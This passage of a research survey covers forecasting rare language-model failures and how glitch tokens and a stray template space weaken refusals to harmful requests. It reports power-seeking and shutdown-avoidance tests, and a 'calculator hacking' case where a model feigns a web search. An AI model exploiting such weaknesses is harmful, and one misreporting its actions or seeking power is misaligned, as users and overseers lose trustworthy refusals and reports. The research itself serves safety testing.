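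Noise tests also exposed defences that did not work. Several published methods seemed to protect ImageNet classifiers, but other researchers later showed that they only made the usual attack software fail. Ford and colleagues found that none of these methods reduced errors in Gaussian noise either. A noise test takes much less work than a thorough attack, so it could have revealed the problem earlier.

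### Later work on the link

If the two kinds of error share a cause, reducing one should reduce the other. This has mostly held only when models are trained against attacks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models and found that adversarial training usually improved resistance to random changes too. The reverse did not generally hold, and methods designed for random changes gave up some resistance to attacks.

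The half-space formula helps explain this asymmetry, because even a huge cut in the error rate moves the nearest error only a little farther away. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) measured a similarly modest gain in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. After training on Gaussian noise, an ImageNet model's accuracy under a very small attack rose from 41.1% to 49.0%.

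Rusak and colleagues disputed the other direction, that adversarial training makes models more robust to corruptions. On a benchmark of 15 corruptions such as noise, blur and snow, an adversarially trained ImageNet model scored 29.1%, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary one. Their averages imply that it did worse even on the three kinds of noise, scoring under 20% compared with about 27%. It did worse partly because it was also much less accurate on clean pictures. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, traced much of the disagreement to the strength of the attacks used in training. On CIFAR-10, training against very small attacks raised accuracy on corrupted pictures from 74.5% to 82.7%, while training against the usual stronger attacks lowered it to 73.8%. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, training against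 even well-chosen attacks added less than one percentage point.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They divided each model's accuracy on altered pictures by its accuracy on clean ones. Averaged over ten kinds of alteration, including rotation and changes of colour, this score stayed at about 0.85 after adversarial training, but for Gaussian noise alone it rose from 0.81 to between 0.91 and 0.96. Their data therefore support the link for noise but count against extending it to every odd-looking input.

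Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) suggest a reason for the difference in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Both noise training and adversarial training teach a model to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns of light and dark. This helps with noise and many kinds of blur, which mainly disturb fine detail, but hurts with fog and low contrast, which disturb the broad patterns. On images with the most severe loss of contrast, adversarial training cut accuracy from 86% to 55%. The explanation is incomplete, because training on noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as simulated fog made a model worse at labelling the foggy images.

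Gaussian noise seems to be more closely connected to attacks than other changes to pictures are. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) tested adding noise inside a network to protect it. It found that noise modelled on the network's reactions to Gaussian-noised pictures protected it about as well as noise modelled on its reactions to attacks, at least when the attacker had full access to the network. Noise modelled on its reactions to other changes to the pictures protected it less.

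Researchers have also studied whether geometry makes attacks on clean pictures unavoidable. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proved that, for artificial data spread over spheres, a model's error rate puts an upper limit on the average distance from a data point to the nearest error. Such theorems need the data to be widely spread out, and real pictures aren't. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, estimated that the spread of CIFAR-10 pictures would allow an imperfect classifier to withstand a standard attack on more than 93% of them. They concluded that this sort of geometry is not the main reason existing classifiers fail. The isoperimetric inequality still holds for noisy pictures, because the testers add the Gaussian noise themselves.

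Researchers have not settled why attacks on clean pictures are so easy. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on three sets of pictures, each at four sizes. Real classes of pictures filled such a tiny part of the available space that one of the best-known theorems gave no useful prediction. Attacks still became easier as pictures grew. The average squared change per colour value needed to fool one model on 90% of pictures fell tenfold from the smallest size to the largest. The team could not determine whether the cause lies in the pictures, the geometry or the design of the networks.

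### What carries over to language models

The argument applies to language models only by analogy, and the analogy is weak in several places. Text is discrete, so nobody can move a prompt 0.23 of the way towards another prompt. But a model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and researchers can add Gaussian noise to that. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) describes such a test on models that match pictures with text. The isoperimetric inequality also holds in the space of embeddings, but an attacker who can only type cannot reach most points in that space, and the nearest error may not correspond to any text.

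Counting changed tokens avoids this problem, but the argument then requires the tokens to be independent. Suppose someone builds 1,000-token prompts by drawing every token independently, and 1% of these prompts cause some failure. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about independent random quantities, implies that an attacker could make at least half of the prompts fail by changing at most 67 tokens in each. But prompts built this way are gibberish, and the inequality doesn't apply to real text, because each word in real text depends on the words around it.

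There is also no agreed measure of how far apart two prompts are. Adding one token, such as "not", can reverse a prompt's meaning, and a paraphrase may preserve the meaning even if it changes every token. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) defines an attack without using distance, requiring only a rule for which inputs count as versions of each other. Adversarial prompts can be defined this way, but the half-space formula still needs a distance. The assumption that a small change doesn't change the right answer also fails, since replacing one word can turn a harmless request into one that a model should refuse.

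The most important difference between image classifiers and language models is what counts as an error. In the image experiments, a wrong label is a failure whether noise or an attacker causes it, so both tests concern the same set E. A language model can fail in many ways. If random typing mistakes sometimes make it produce gibberish, a similar theorem could show at most that other nearby prompts also produce gibberish. It would not show that nearby prompts produce dangerous instructions, just as the panda's poodle errors did not indicate the closer error with a different label. The analogy is better for under-refusals. If small typing mistakes occasionally lead a model to answer a request it should refuse, the anomaly and the attacker's goal are the same kind of failure.

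Researchers could test this version of the analogy much as Ford and colleagues tested theirs. For each of many forbidden requests, they would measure how often random rewording gets an answer, then search for the smallest deliberate rewording that reliably gets one. If the requests answered most often after random rewording also need the smallest deliberate changes, random failures would help predict exploitable ones. Forecasts based on rare failures in repeated sampling, by contrast, need no measure of distance between prompts.

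## Forecasting serious failures from rare ones in language models

A developer who tries 1,000 queries and sees no failures can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of such queries fail. If the model then answers a million of them a day, that still allows about 3,000 failures a day. A larger test helps, but almost no test includes as many queries as the model will receive after release. Researchers have therefore tried to learn from the queries that did not fail by measuring how close each one came to failing.

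### What a single answer hides

The forecasts use each query's elicitation probability, its chance of producing the unwanted behaviour on a single try. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured it directly, through repeated sampling. They gave five small safety-trained models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak wording. They first took one answer per request, always choosing the most likely token. Then they sampled 10,000 answers per request, and another model judged which were harmful.

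| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes probably explain little of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. Although 10,000 answers give the judge many chances to make a mistake, it found a harmful answer to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo. For many requests, a refusal seems to mean that a harmful answer is unlikely but still possible.

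### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set out the problem that later forecasts build on. They tried to estimate how often a model produces a certain output on random inputs from a precisely defined source, when that output is too rare to show up in a sample. They used very small language models and treated one particular next token as the "failure". Its true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured by running 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method they tested could run the model only 65,536 times.

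The best methods used *importance sampling*. They draw inputs from a skewed source that makes the rare output more common, then correct for the skew. If the skewed source produces an input 1,000 times as often as the original source does, a failure on that input counts as one thousandth of a failure. In symbols, with p(x) and q(x) the probabilities of input x under the original and skewed sources,

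P(failure) = average over inputs drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x)] × [1 if x fails, 0 if not].

This works only if the search finds inputs that fail. Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the numbers inside the model, which needs no failing input. That did worse than importance sampling but better than random sampling. They remained interested in it because a failing input can be impossible to find even when its probability is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose output looks random. It is possible to work out roughly how often a chosen output should occur without being able to find an input that produces it.

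Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to small models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that the best method depends on whether overestimates or underestimates matter more. Their own estimator was usually more accurate when both counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation could do better because it tended to guess too high. That bias may be useful to someone checking a model for catastrophic failures.

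### The Gumbel-tail method

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Anthropic, measure the elicitation probability p of every query in a small test and extrapolate from the highest values instead of searching for failures.

Raw probabilities extrapolate badly because they cannot exceed 1 and because most of them crowd together near zero. So the first step converts each p into an *elicitation score*:

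ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The inner logarithm spreads out tiny probabilities, and the outer one lets the score grow without limit as p approaches 1. A query with p = 0.0001 scores −2.22, and one with p = 0.5 scores 0.37.

The second step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. For a wide range of distributions, the highest of many independent draws tends towards one of three families as the number of draws grows. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores belong to the *Gumbel* family. If so, S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ, falls exponentially among the highest scores, and its logarithm is close to a straight line:

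ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a is negative.

The score that one query in n exceeds is the point where S equals 1/n, so

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore raises the top score by the same amount.

The method finds a and b by fitting a line by least squares to the ten highest test scores. In a test with 1,000 scores, the highest is treated as the level that about one query in 1,000 reaches, the second highest as the level that about two in 1,000 reach, and so on. The method then extends the line to the number of queries expected in deployment and converts the resulting score back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

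They chose the Gumbel family by analogy with training. When developers train larger models, the logarithm of the average error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation used. Picking the most effective of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar line. This is a good reason to try the method, but whether the line holds for a given model and behaviour has to be tested.

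### A worked forecast

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.0001, and the top 0.1%, a single query, reaches 0.001. These two points are enough to draw the line by hand. A tenfold increase in queries reduces −ln p by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91, and the forecast applies the same proportional reduction to each further tenfold increase.

| Queries | −ln p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
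|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | −1.64 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | −1.07 | 5.4% |

A forecast that simply extended the tenfold rise in p would give 10% for 100,000 queries and 1,000% for ten million, which is impossible.

Jones and colleagues use the line to estimate three measures of risk. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. In the example, it is about 2% for 100,000 queries. A developer can use it to judge how reliable the best attack is likely to be. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one query in 6.6 million would produce the behaviour more than 10% of the time.

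The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The combined chance of a failure can be high even when each query looks fairly safe. If the line holds, the riskiest 1,000 of the 100,000 queries would together have about a 40% chance of producing at least one failure, although none of them is likely to fail much more than one time in 50. In the original test, the riskiest 1% had a combined chance of less than 1%, so the developer would almost certainly have seen no failures from them.

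### How accurate the forecasts were

To simulate misuse, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. In most experiments, p was the probability that the model would answer a query with one fixed harmful sentence. This probability takes a single run of the model to compute. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p in sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with the true maximum.

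They also ran a simpler *log-normal* forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test. Ordinary queries dominate that fit, while the Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten highest scores. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
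| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The worst-query forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but its average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than a thousandfold on average. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average error by about 0.7 powers of ten. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

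The direction of the error also matters, because an underestimate gives a developer false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases and the log-normal method in 72%.

Checking for a fixed sentence is a poor way to measure harm, since a model can give the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 answers per query and checking each for a key term. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. The cases that matter most are those where no test query produced the behaviour more than half the time but some later query did. The forecasts gave warning in 75% of these cases, but this recall figure doesn't show how many warnings were false.

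The forecasts also helped researchers choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attack queries. Choices based on the forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a hundredfold.

### Power-seeking choices

The method also applies when no one is attacking the model. Companies adapt a model to a job with a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the user may never see, and an unlucky choice of instructions could change how the model behaves. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 107 two-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In one question, a government agency lets the model choose between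 analysing data for existing policies and designing new ones, and choosing to design policies counts as power-seeking.

Here the Gumbel-tail method's worst-query forecasts had an average error of 0.06 powers of ten, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. These errors are small partly because many of the probabilities were already high. On questions where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the errors rose to 0.19 and 0.28. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers averaged the model's choices over ten questions. The Gumbel-tail method had a much clearer advantage in forecasting how many system prompts would make the model favour the misaligned answer, with an error of about 1 power of ten, compared with 4 for the log-normal method.

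This is decent evidence that the tail is regular enough to forecast even when nobody is trying to break the model. It is weaker evidence about power-seeking itself because, as Jones and colleagues note, a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

### Where the line fails

All of these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Unlike the simulated attackers in the study, real attackers learn from their failures and change their approach. The study also tested forecasts only for deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the tests, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require running a billion queries.

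The most direct later test, Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), gave a worse result. It used real users' messages to chatbots, taken from the public WildChat collection and limited to those marked as toxic. A reply counted as a failure if it began with an offensive word. Across eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, the forecast underestimated the worst case every time. In one example, which Schwarzer and Niekum chose to show a large error, the forecast from 250 messages to 2,050 was about 60 times too low, although the extrapolation was only about eightfold.

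The paper's mathematical analysis separates three sources of error. One is noise in the top scores, which tends to make a line through ten points climb too fast. That fits the earlier finding that the method overestimated more often than it underestimated. Another is a curved tail, which can make the forecast too high or too low.

The third is the most worrying for anyone hoping to learn from small failures. Suppose one message in 5,000 is an unusual kind that the model handles very badly. A test of 250 messages will probably contain none, so the line describes only ordinary messages and the forecast is too low. Better curve-fitting cannot correct this, because the test contains no information about these unusual messages.

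A difference between test and deployment can have the same effect. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be, by standard statistical measures, almost identical and still differ by any amount in their worst cases. They also ran a game in which a model had to keep a password secret. When the test contained only the mildest family of attacks and deployment contained the others, the forecast's squared error more than quadrupled.

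To fix this, they retrain the model so that its worst cases follow the line. Retraining cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game, and a gentler version cut it by a factor of about three on the toxic messages. Training against a risk score can teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked for this in a retrained model with 4 billion parameters, which leaked the password in none of 8,064 sampled replies, compared with 388 before retraining.

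### How much wording matters

Angell and colleagues addressed another weakness, the reliance on one fixed harmful sentence. They applied importance sampling to the model's answers instead of its inputs. They sampled from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, then corrected for the alteration. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial systems.

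Because their estimates took less computation, the researchers could measure how much ordinary changes of wording matter. They had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, with no attempt to defeat the safety training. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability was about five in a trillion as first written and 1.5 in 1,000 in the riskiest rewording. A developer who tests a single phrasing and finds it safe has learned little about the others. This variation also helps explain how a test could miss a risky kind of query.

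Estimates from 30% of the rewordings accurately predicted the worst case among the other 70%. This was easier than most real forecasts because the second set was only about twice the size of the first and, since the split was random, nearly every request would have had rewordings in both sets.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer with access to past conversations can make the test resemble deployment much more closely. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes real ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the unreleased model write the next reply. The share of replies that contain misbehaviour is the forecast, without extrapolation. OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*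 (2026) that it had begun using the method before releases.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5-series models. For kinds whose frequency changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the subset that allowed a comparison with OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model.

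The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real systems, which better engineering may fix.

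Replaying conversations can still miss very rare failures. As they point out, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is about one in ten. For failures that rare, a developer still has to extrapolate or deliberately search for them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) takes the second approach by concentrating its tests on inputs where a model is likely to fail. It estimates error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% to within about 1% of their value, though these are still far higher than one in 10 million.

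### The same failure, only rarer

The early signal in the Gumbel-tail method is a small probability of the behaviour the developer fears. Among the three meanings of "precursor", this is close to the same flaw in a mild form, except that the failure is just as severe and only less frequent. The method therefore gives good reason to take under-refusals seriously. If a user gets one harmful answer and can never get it again, the query may have an elicitation probability of one in 1,000, and some of the millions of other queries will probably have a higher one. A bounty programme that pays only for reproducible failures would miss this early signal.

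A line fitted to one behaviour forecasts only that behaviour, so the method gives no similar reason to worry about gibberish or a broken data file. Researchers can also measure how often odd outputs reach rare extremes. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often ten open models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, and how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long ones. They estimated each rare event's probability in stages, much as a one-in-a-million chance can be estimated as six successive one-in-ten chances, and needed as few as 200 queries.

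Their prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers, so the results allow comparisons between models but don't show how often users would see such answers. The estimates also changed substantially with the method of generating prompts. The behaviours they chose matter mainly because long answers waste computing power, and they did not test whether the models most prone to these behaviours also give more harmful answers.

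## Laboratory tests of odd tokens and formatting errors

Researchers can test whether glitch tokens and formatting errors make a model easier to misuse by putting them into harmful requests and checking whether the model still refuses. This is a more direct test than measuring how often the model rambles, which doesn't show how easily it can be misused. Some errors in reading input seem to weaken refusals, but the most conspicuous errors are not always the dangerous ones.

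### How text becomes tokens

Before a model receives any text, a program called a *tokenizer* splits it into tokens. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by *byte-pair encoding*. This method starts with single characters or bytes, finds the most common adjacent pair in a large body of text, and merges it into a new vocabulary entry. It repeats this step until the vocabulary reaches a set size, often more than 100,000 entries. For example, it might merge "t" and "h" first, then "th" and "e". Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words remain in several pieces.

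The model then looks up each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. These numbers start out random and become useful as the model trains on sentences containing the token. Problems arise when a string is common in the text used to build the tokenizer but almost absent from the text used to train the model. For example, a developer might build the vocabulary from raw web pages and then filter out the junk before training. The junk strings keep their vocabulary entries, but the model has little chance to learn what they mean. It also can't infer their meaning from their spelling, because it receives only each token's number.

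Merging also produces fragments that the tokenizer needs to build longer words but that rarely occur alone. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) gives an example in which the model handles the word "Infrastructure" normally but fails on a fragment of it.

### From one username to thousands of tokens

Jessica Rumbelow and a co-author who writes as mwatkins drew attention to the problem in 2023. Their posts, which CronoDAS and Arnold list in *Glitch Tokens*, took their title from "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own entry in the vocabulary of some OpenAI models. When asked to repeat the name, one of these models replied "Distribute".

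Land and Bartolo (2024) developed a procedure for finding such tokens. They first used numerical indicators to identify tokens that were probably undertrained, then tested each candidate by asking the model to repeat it (*How Many Glitch Tokens Hide in Popular LLMs?*, an online repost of their results).

In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, to repeat every token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters. A token counted as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. They found 7,895 glitch tokens, about 4% of the 182,517 entries across three vocabularies.

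Most of the resulting errors look harmless. The models misspelled the token, gave an unrelated word, repeated the question or printed random punctuation. Replies to glitch tokens were on average more than three times as long as replies to normal ones. Some of the "glitches" were not really errors. When GPT-4 declined to repeat an offensive word, Li and colleagues classed the refusal as a glitch symptom, although the model had probably processed the word correctly.

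Testing a whole vocabulary takes a long time, so later researchers looked for faster methods. Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens tend to have similar embeddings and searched near known ones. *GlitchProber* (2024) looks for unusual activity inside the model, and *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues) searches for tokens that make the model's predictions especially uncertain. The language model security scanner garak also has a test of 100 suspected glitch tokens, but it is switched off by default.

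### How the definition affects the count

Tang and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry in ten open models on the same three tasks. Llama-3.1-8B failed at least one task on 17.17% of its entries, and Qwen3.8-27B on 11.86%. These rates are far higher than those reported in 2024, but much of the total depends on how a glitch token is defined.

| Definition of a glitch | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
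|---|---|---|
| Fails to repeat the token | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |
| Fails to repeat or spell it | 16,579 (12.9%) | 23,706 (9.5%) |
| Fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters | 22,026 (17.2%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |

For about a quarter of the Llama glitch tokens and a fifth of the Qwen ones, the model could repeat and spell the token but miscounted its characters. A model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters. Tang and colleagues reply that the models count correctly for at least 80% of each vocabulary, so these failures reflect something about the particular tokens. That is a reasonable defence of the test as a measure of how well a model handles a token's spelling, but it doesn't show that a miscount is a sign of the erratic behaviour that made SolidGoldMagikarp famous.

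Even the repetition test is strict, since the reply must match the token byte for byte. The number of failures also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-70B has the same vocabulary as the 8B version but failed on 15,878 entries instead of 22,026. The larger model may have learned more from the same rare examples or be better at following the instructions. Changes in testing also affect the count. Tang and colleagues found 6,240 glitch tokens in one small Mistral model, nearly as many as Li's group had found in seven models, including a small Mistral model.

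Stricter tests give much lower figures. vauban's *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis*, the documentation for a software tool, reports that about 0.3% to 0.6% of tokens are anomalous in two small Qwen models. All 22 tokens it confirmed as glitches made the model produce incoherent text. This source is weaker than the academic studies, but its definition is closer to what most people would call a glitch.

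How much a glitch token affects an answer depends on whether the model needs that token to answer correctly. In one example from Tang and colleagues, removing the space from the two-word name of an icon library made a model describe a game about building forts. When the researchers built three tasks around each of 2,000 glitch tokens per model, the models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens. Glitch tokens had little effect on ordinary benchmark questions. Only 1.9% of the questions contained one, and replacing it changed whether the answer was right in only seven of the 489 cases where replacement was possible.

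The study also states that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but the anomalies it cites are poor evidence that those models have badly trained vocabulary entries. For GPT-6, it cites a user's bug report about endless repetition, which can have other causes. For Opus 5, it cites a forum post about a short message, made up of ordinary words and punctuation, that the model mistakes for an unfinished document.

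### Repairing a token without changing the model

Tang and colleagues tried to repair glitch tokens by deleting the merging rules behind every one of them, so that the tokenizer would give the model smaller pieces instead. This repaired 37% of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B. But other words used the same fragments, so the change also broke 10% of the normal tokens in Llama and 6% in Qwen, leaving both models with more glitches than before.

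GlitchPatch, the method they developed instead, does not change the tokenizer. For each glitch token, it searches in advance for other tokens that together spell the same text, tests several combinations and stores one that works. When the glitch token later appears in a message, the program swaps in the stored replacement. This repaired 85% of the glitch tokens across the ten models and cut the average share of the vocabulary affected from 14.9% to 2.3%.

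Smaller pieces make any word easier to spell or count, so some of the improvement might be unrelated to poor training. But this can't explain most of the improvement, because the method also repaired 82% of the tokens that had failed the repetition test. The text was the same before and after, so these failures came from how the tokenizer had divided it.

### Do glitch tokens weaken refusals?

Tang and colleagues cite three earlier studies as evidence that glitch tokens are linked to unsafe output or poor instruction-following. The studies differ widely in how much they support the link to unsafe output.

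Land and Bartolo tested whether models could repeat tokens, not whether they refused harmful requests. Li and colleagues report that glitch tokens can prompt toxic content, but they base this on a single reply, an insult that is of no use to an attacker. Text-Davinci-003, an old OpenAI model, gave that reply to a string of punctuation, which was one of 7,895 tokens.

The third study, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), makes the much stronger claim that simple ways of exploiting glitch tokens readily got past models' safety training. Editing the tokens' embeddings reduced the average rate of unsafe output from 96.36% to 2.87%. Tokens found in one model could also cause unsafe output in others, including commercial systems. The team informed nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. These results show that someone who sets out to exploit glitch tokens can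 succeed, but they don't show how dangerous a typical glitch token is.

The GlitchPatch study, by several of the same researchers, comes closer to answering that. They wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and inserted a random glitch token from that model's list into each request. Another AI model judged an average of 23.4% of the replies unsafe, with rates ranging from 17.3% for Llama-3.1-70B to 30.9% for Mistral-7B.

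The test did not include the same requests without glitch tokens, and the models would presumably have answered some of them anyway. But GlitchPatch changes only how the tokenizer splits the text, so comparing results with and without it is still useful. With GlitchPatch, the unsafe rate fell by 17 percentage points, to 6.1%. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 replies, so its mistakes may account for some of the remaining unsafe replies, but they are unlikely to explain the drop. This is good evidence that badly handled tokens weaken refusals and that repairing the handling restores most of the protection.

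The study also tested three older repair methods, which work inside the model. The methods that fixed more tokens didn't always prevent more unsafe replies, as they should have if failing to repeat a token and failing to refuse were the same flaw. The figures below are averages for the three models in the safety test.

| Repair | Glitch tokens fixed | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 23.4% |
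| GlitchProber | 26% | 21.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 60% | 8.8% |
| GlitchCleaner | 73% | 15.6% |
| GlitchPatch | 87% | 6.1% |

GlitchEdit fixed fewer tokens than GlitchCleaner but left far fewer unsafe replies, and this held for each model separately. GlitchEdit was designed to target unsafe behaviour directly. The results fit two problems with a shared cause better than a single flaw. Poor training of a token can disrupt both spelling and refusal, but a repair may restore one without fully restoring the other. A developer who checks only that the model can repeat the token may therefore miss a remaining safety problem.

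Known glitches far outnumber demonstrated harms. The ten models had a total of 265,098 glitch tokens, counting each model separately. The safety test produced about 700 unsafe replies to 3,000 harmful requests. A user who meets a glitch token by accident will usually just get a wrong or puzzling answer.

The proportion is more useful than the total for deciding whether to investigate a glitch. On net, repairing the token turned an unsafe reply into a safe one for roughly one in six of the harmful requests. That is close to the one in five OSS-Fuzz problems that received a security label, and high for an anomaly that looks like a spelling mistake. The results don't separate tokens that the models couldn't repeat from tokens whose letters they miscounted, so they can't show whether the stranger glitches are more dangerous.

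### A stray space in the template

Before a chat model receives a message, the software around it inserts the message into a *conversation template*, which marks where the instructions, the user's words and the model's reply begin. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, found that adding one space to the end of this template could make a model answer harmful requests. They discovered this when a mistake in another experiment added the space.

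They then gave 100 harmful requests to each of eight small open models, with and without the extra space.

| Model | Harmful replies, normal template | Harmful replies, stray space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

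The study counted a reply as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals, so nonsense could count as harmful too. This rule was right for 74 of the 80 replies that the researchers checked by hand. The effect on Vicuna is far too large to be a measurement error, but the small change for MPT could be one.

Lin and colleagues traced the effect to tokenization. Tokenizers usually merge a space with the word that follows it, so a space on its own is a rare token. In a sample of web text, the token after a lone space was most often a number. They suggest that the stray space therefore prompted models to begin a numbered list, and a reply that begins as a list is less likely to become a refusal. In line with this, no model began its reply with a number under the normal template, but many did with the added space.

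Here, a harmless format change and a serious safety failure seem to have had the same immediate cause. An engineer who noticed only that replies had started to open with numbers would have had good reason to investigate.

The study gives weaker support to the idea that models sensitive to formatting are generally less safe. The two Llama models' predictions changed very little when the space was added, and both models kept refusing. But MPT's predictions changed about as drastically as Vicuna's, while its rate of harmful replies rose by only six percentage points, so a format change can greatly alter a model's predictions without making it much more likely to comply.

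Ordinary users can't normally edit the template, and Lin and colleagues present the space as a way to probe models, not as a practical attack. The later conference version of *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* reports the same behaviour in Claude and GPT-3.5. All of these models are old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the explanation may still apply to newer systems.

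### Formatting and safety in newer models

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports a broader version of that explanation. Models can usually understand a harmful request that contains phonetic misspellings or is split into unfamiliar tokens, but they refuse it less often than the same request in standard form. This is probably because safety training uses far less text than general training, nearly all of it in standard form, so models learn to understand unusual forms better than they learn to refuse harmful requests written in them. However, GlitchPatch, which also splits words in unusual ways, made models refuse more often because it chose pieces they handled well.

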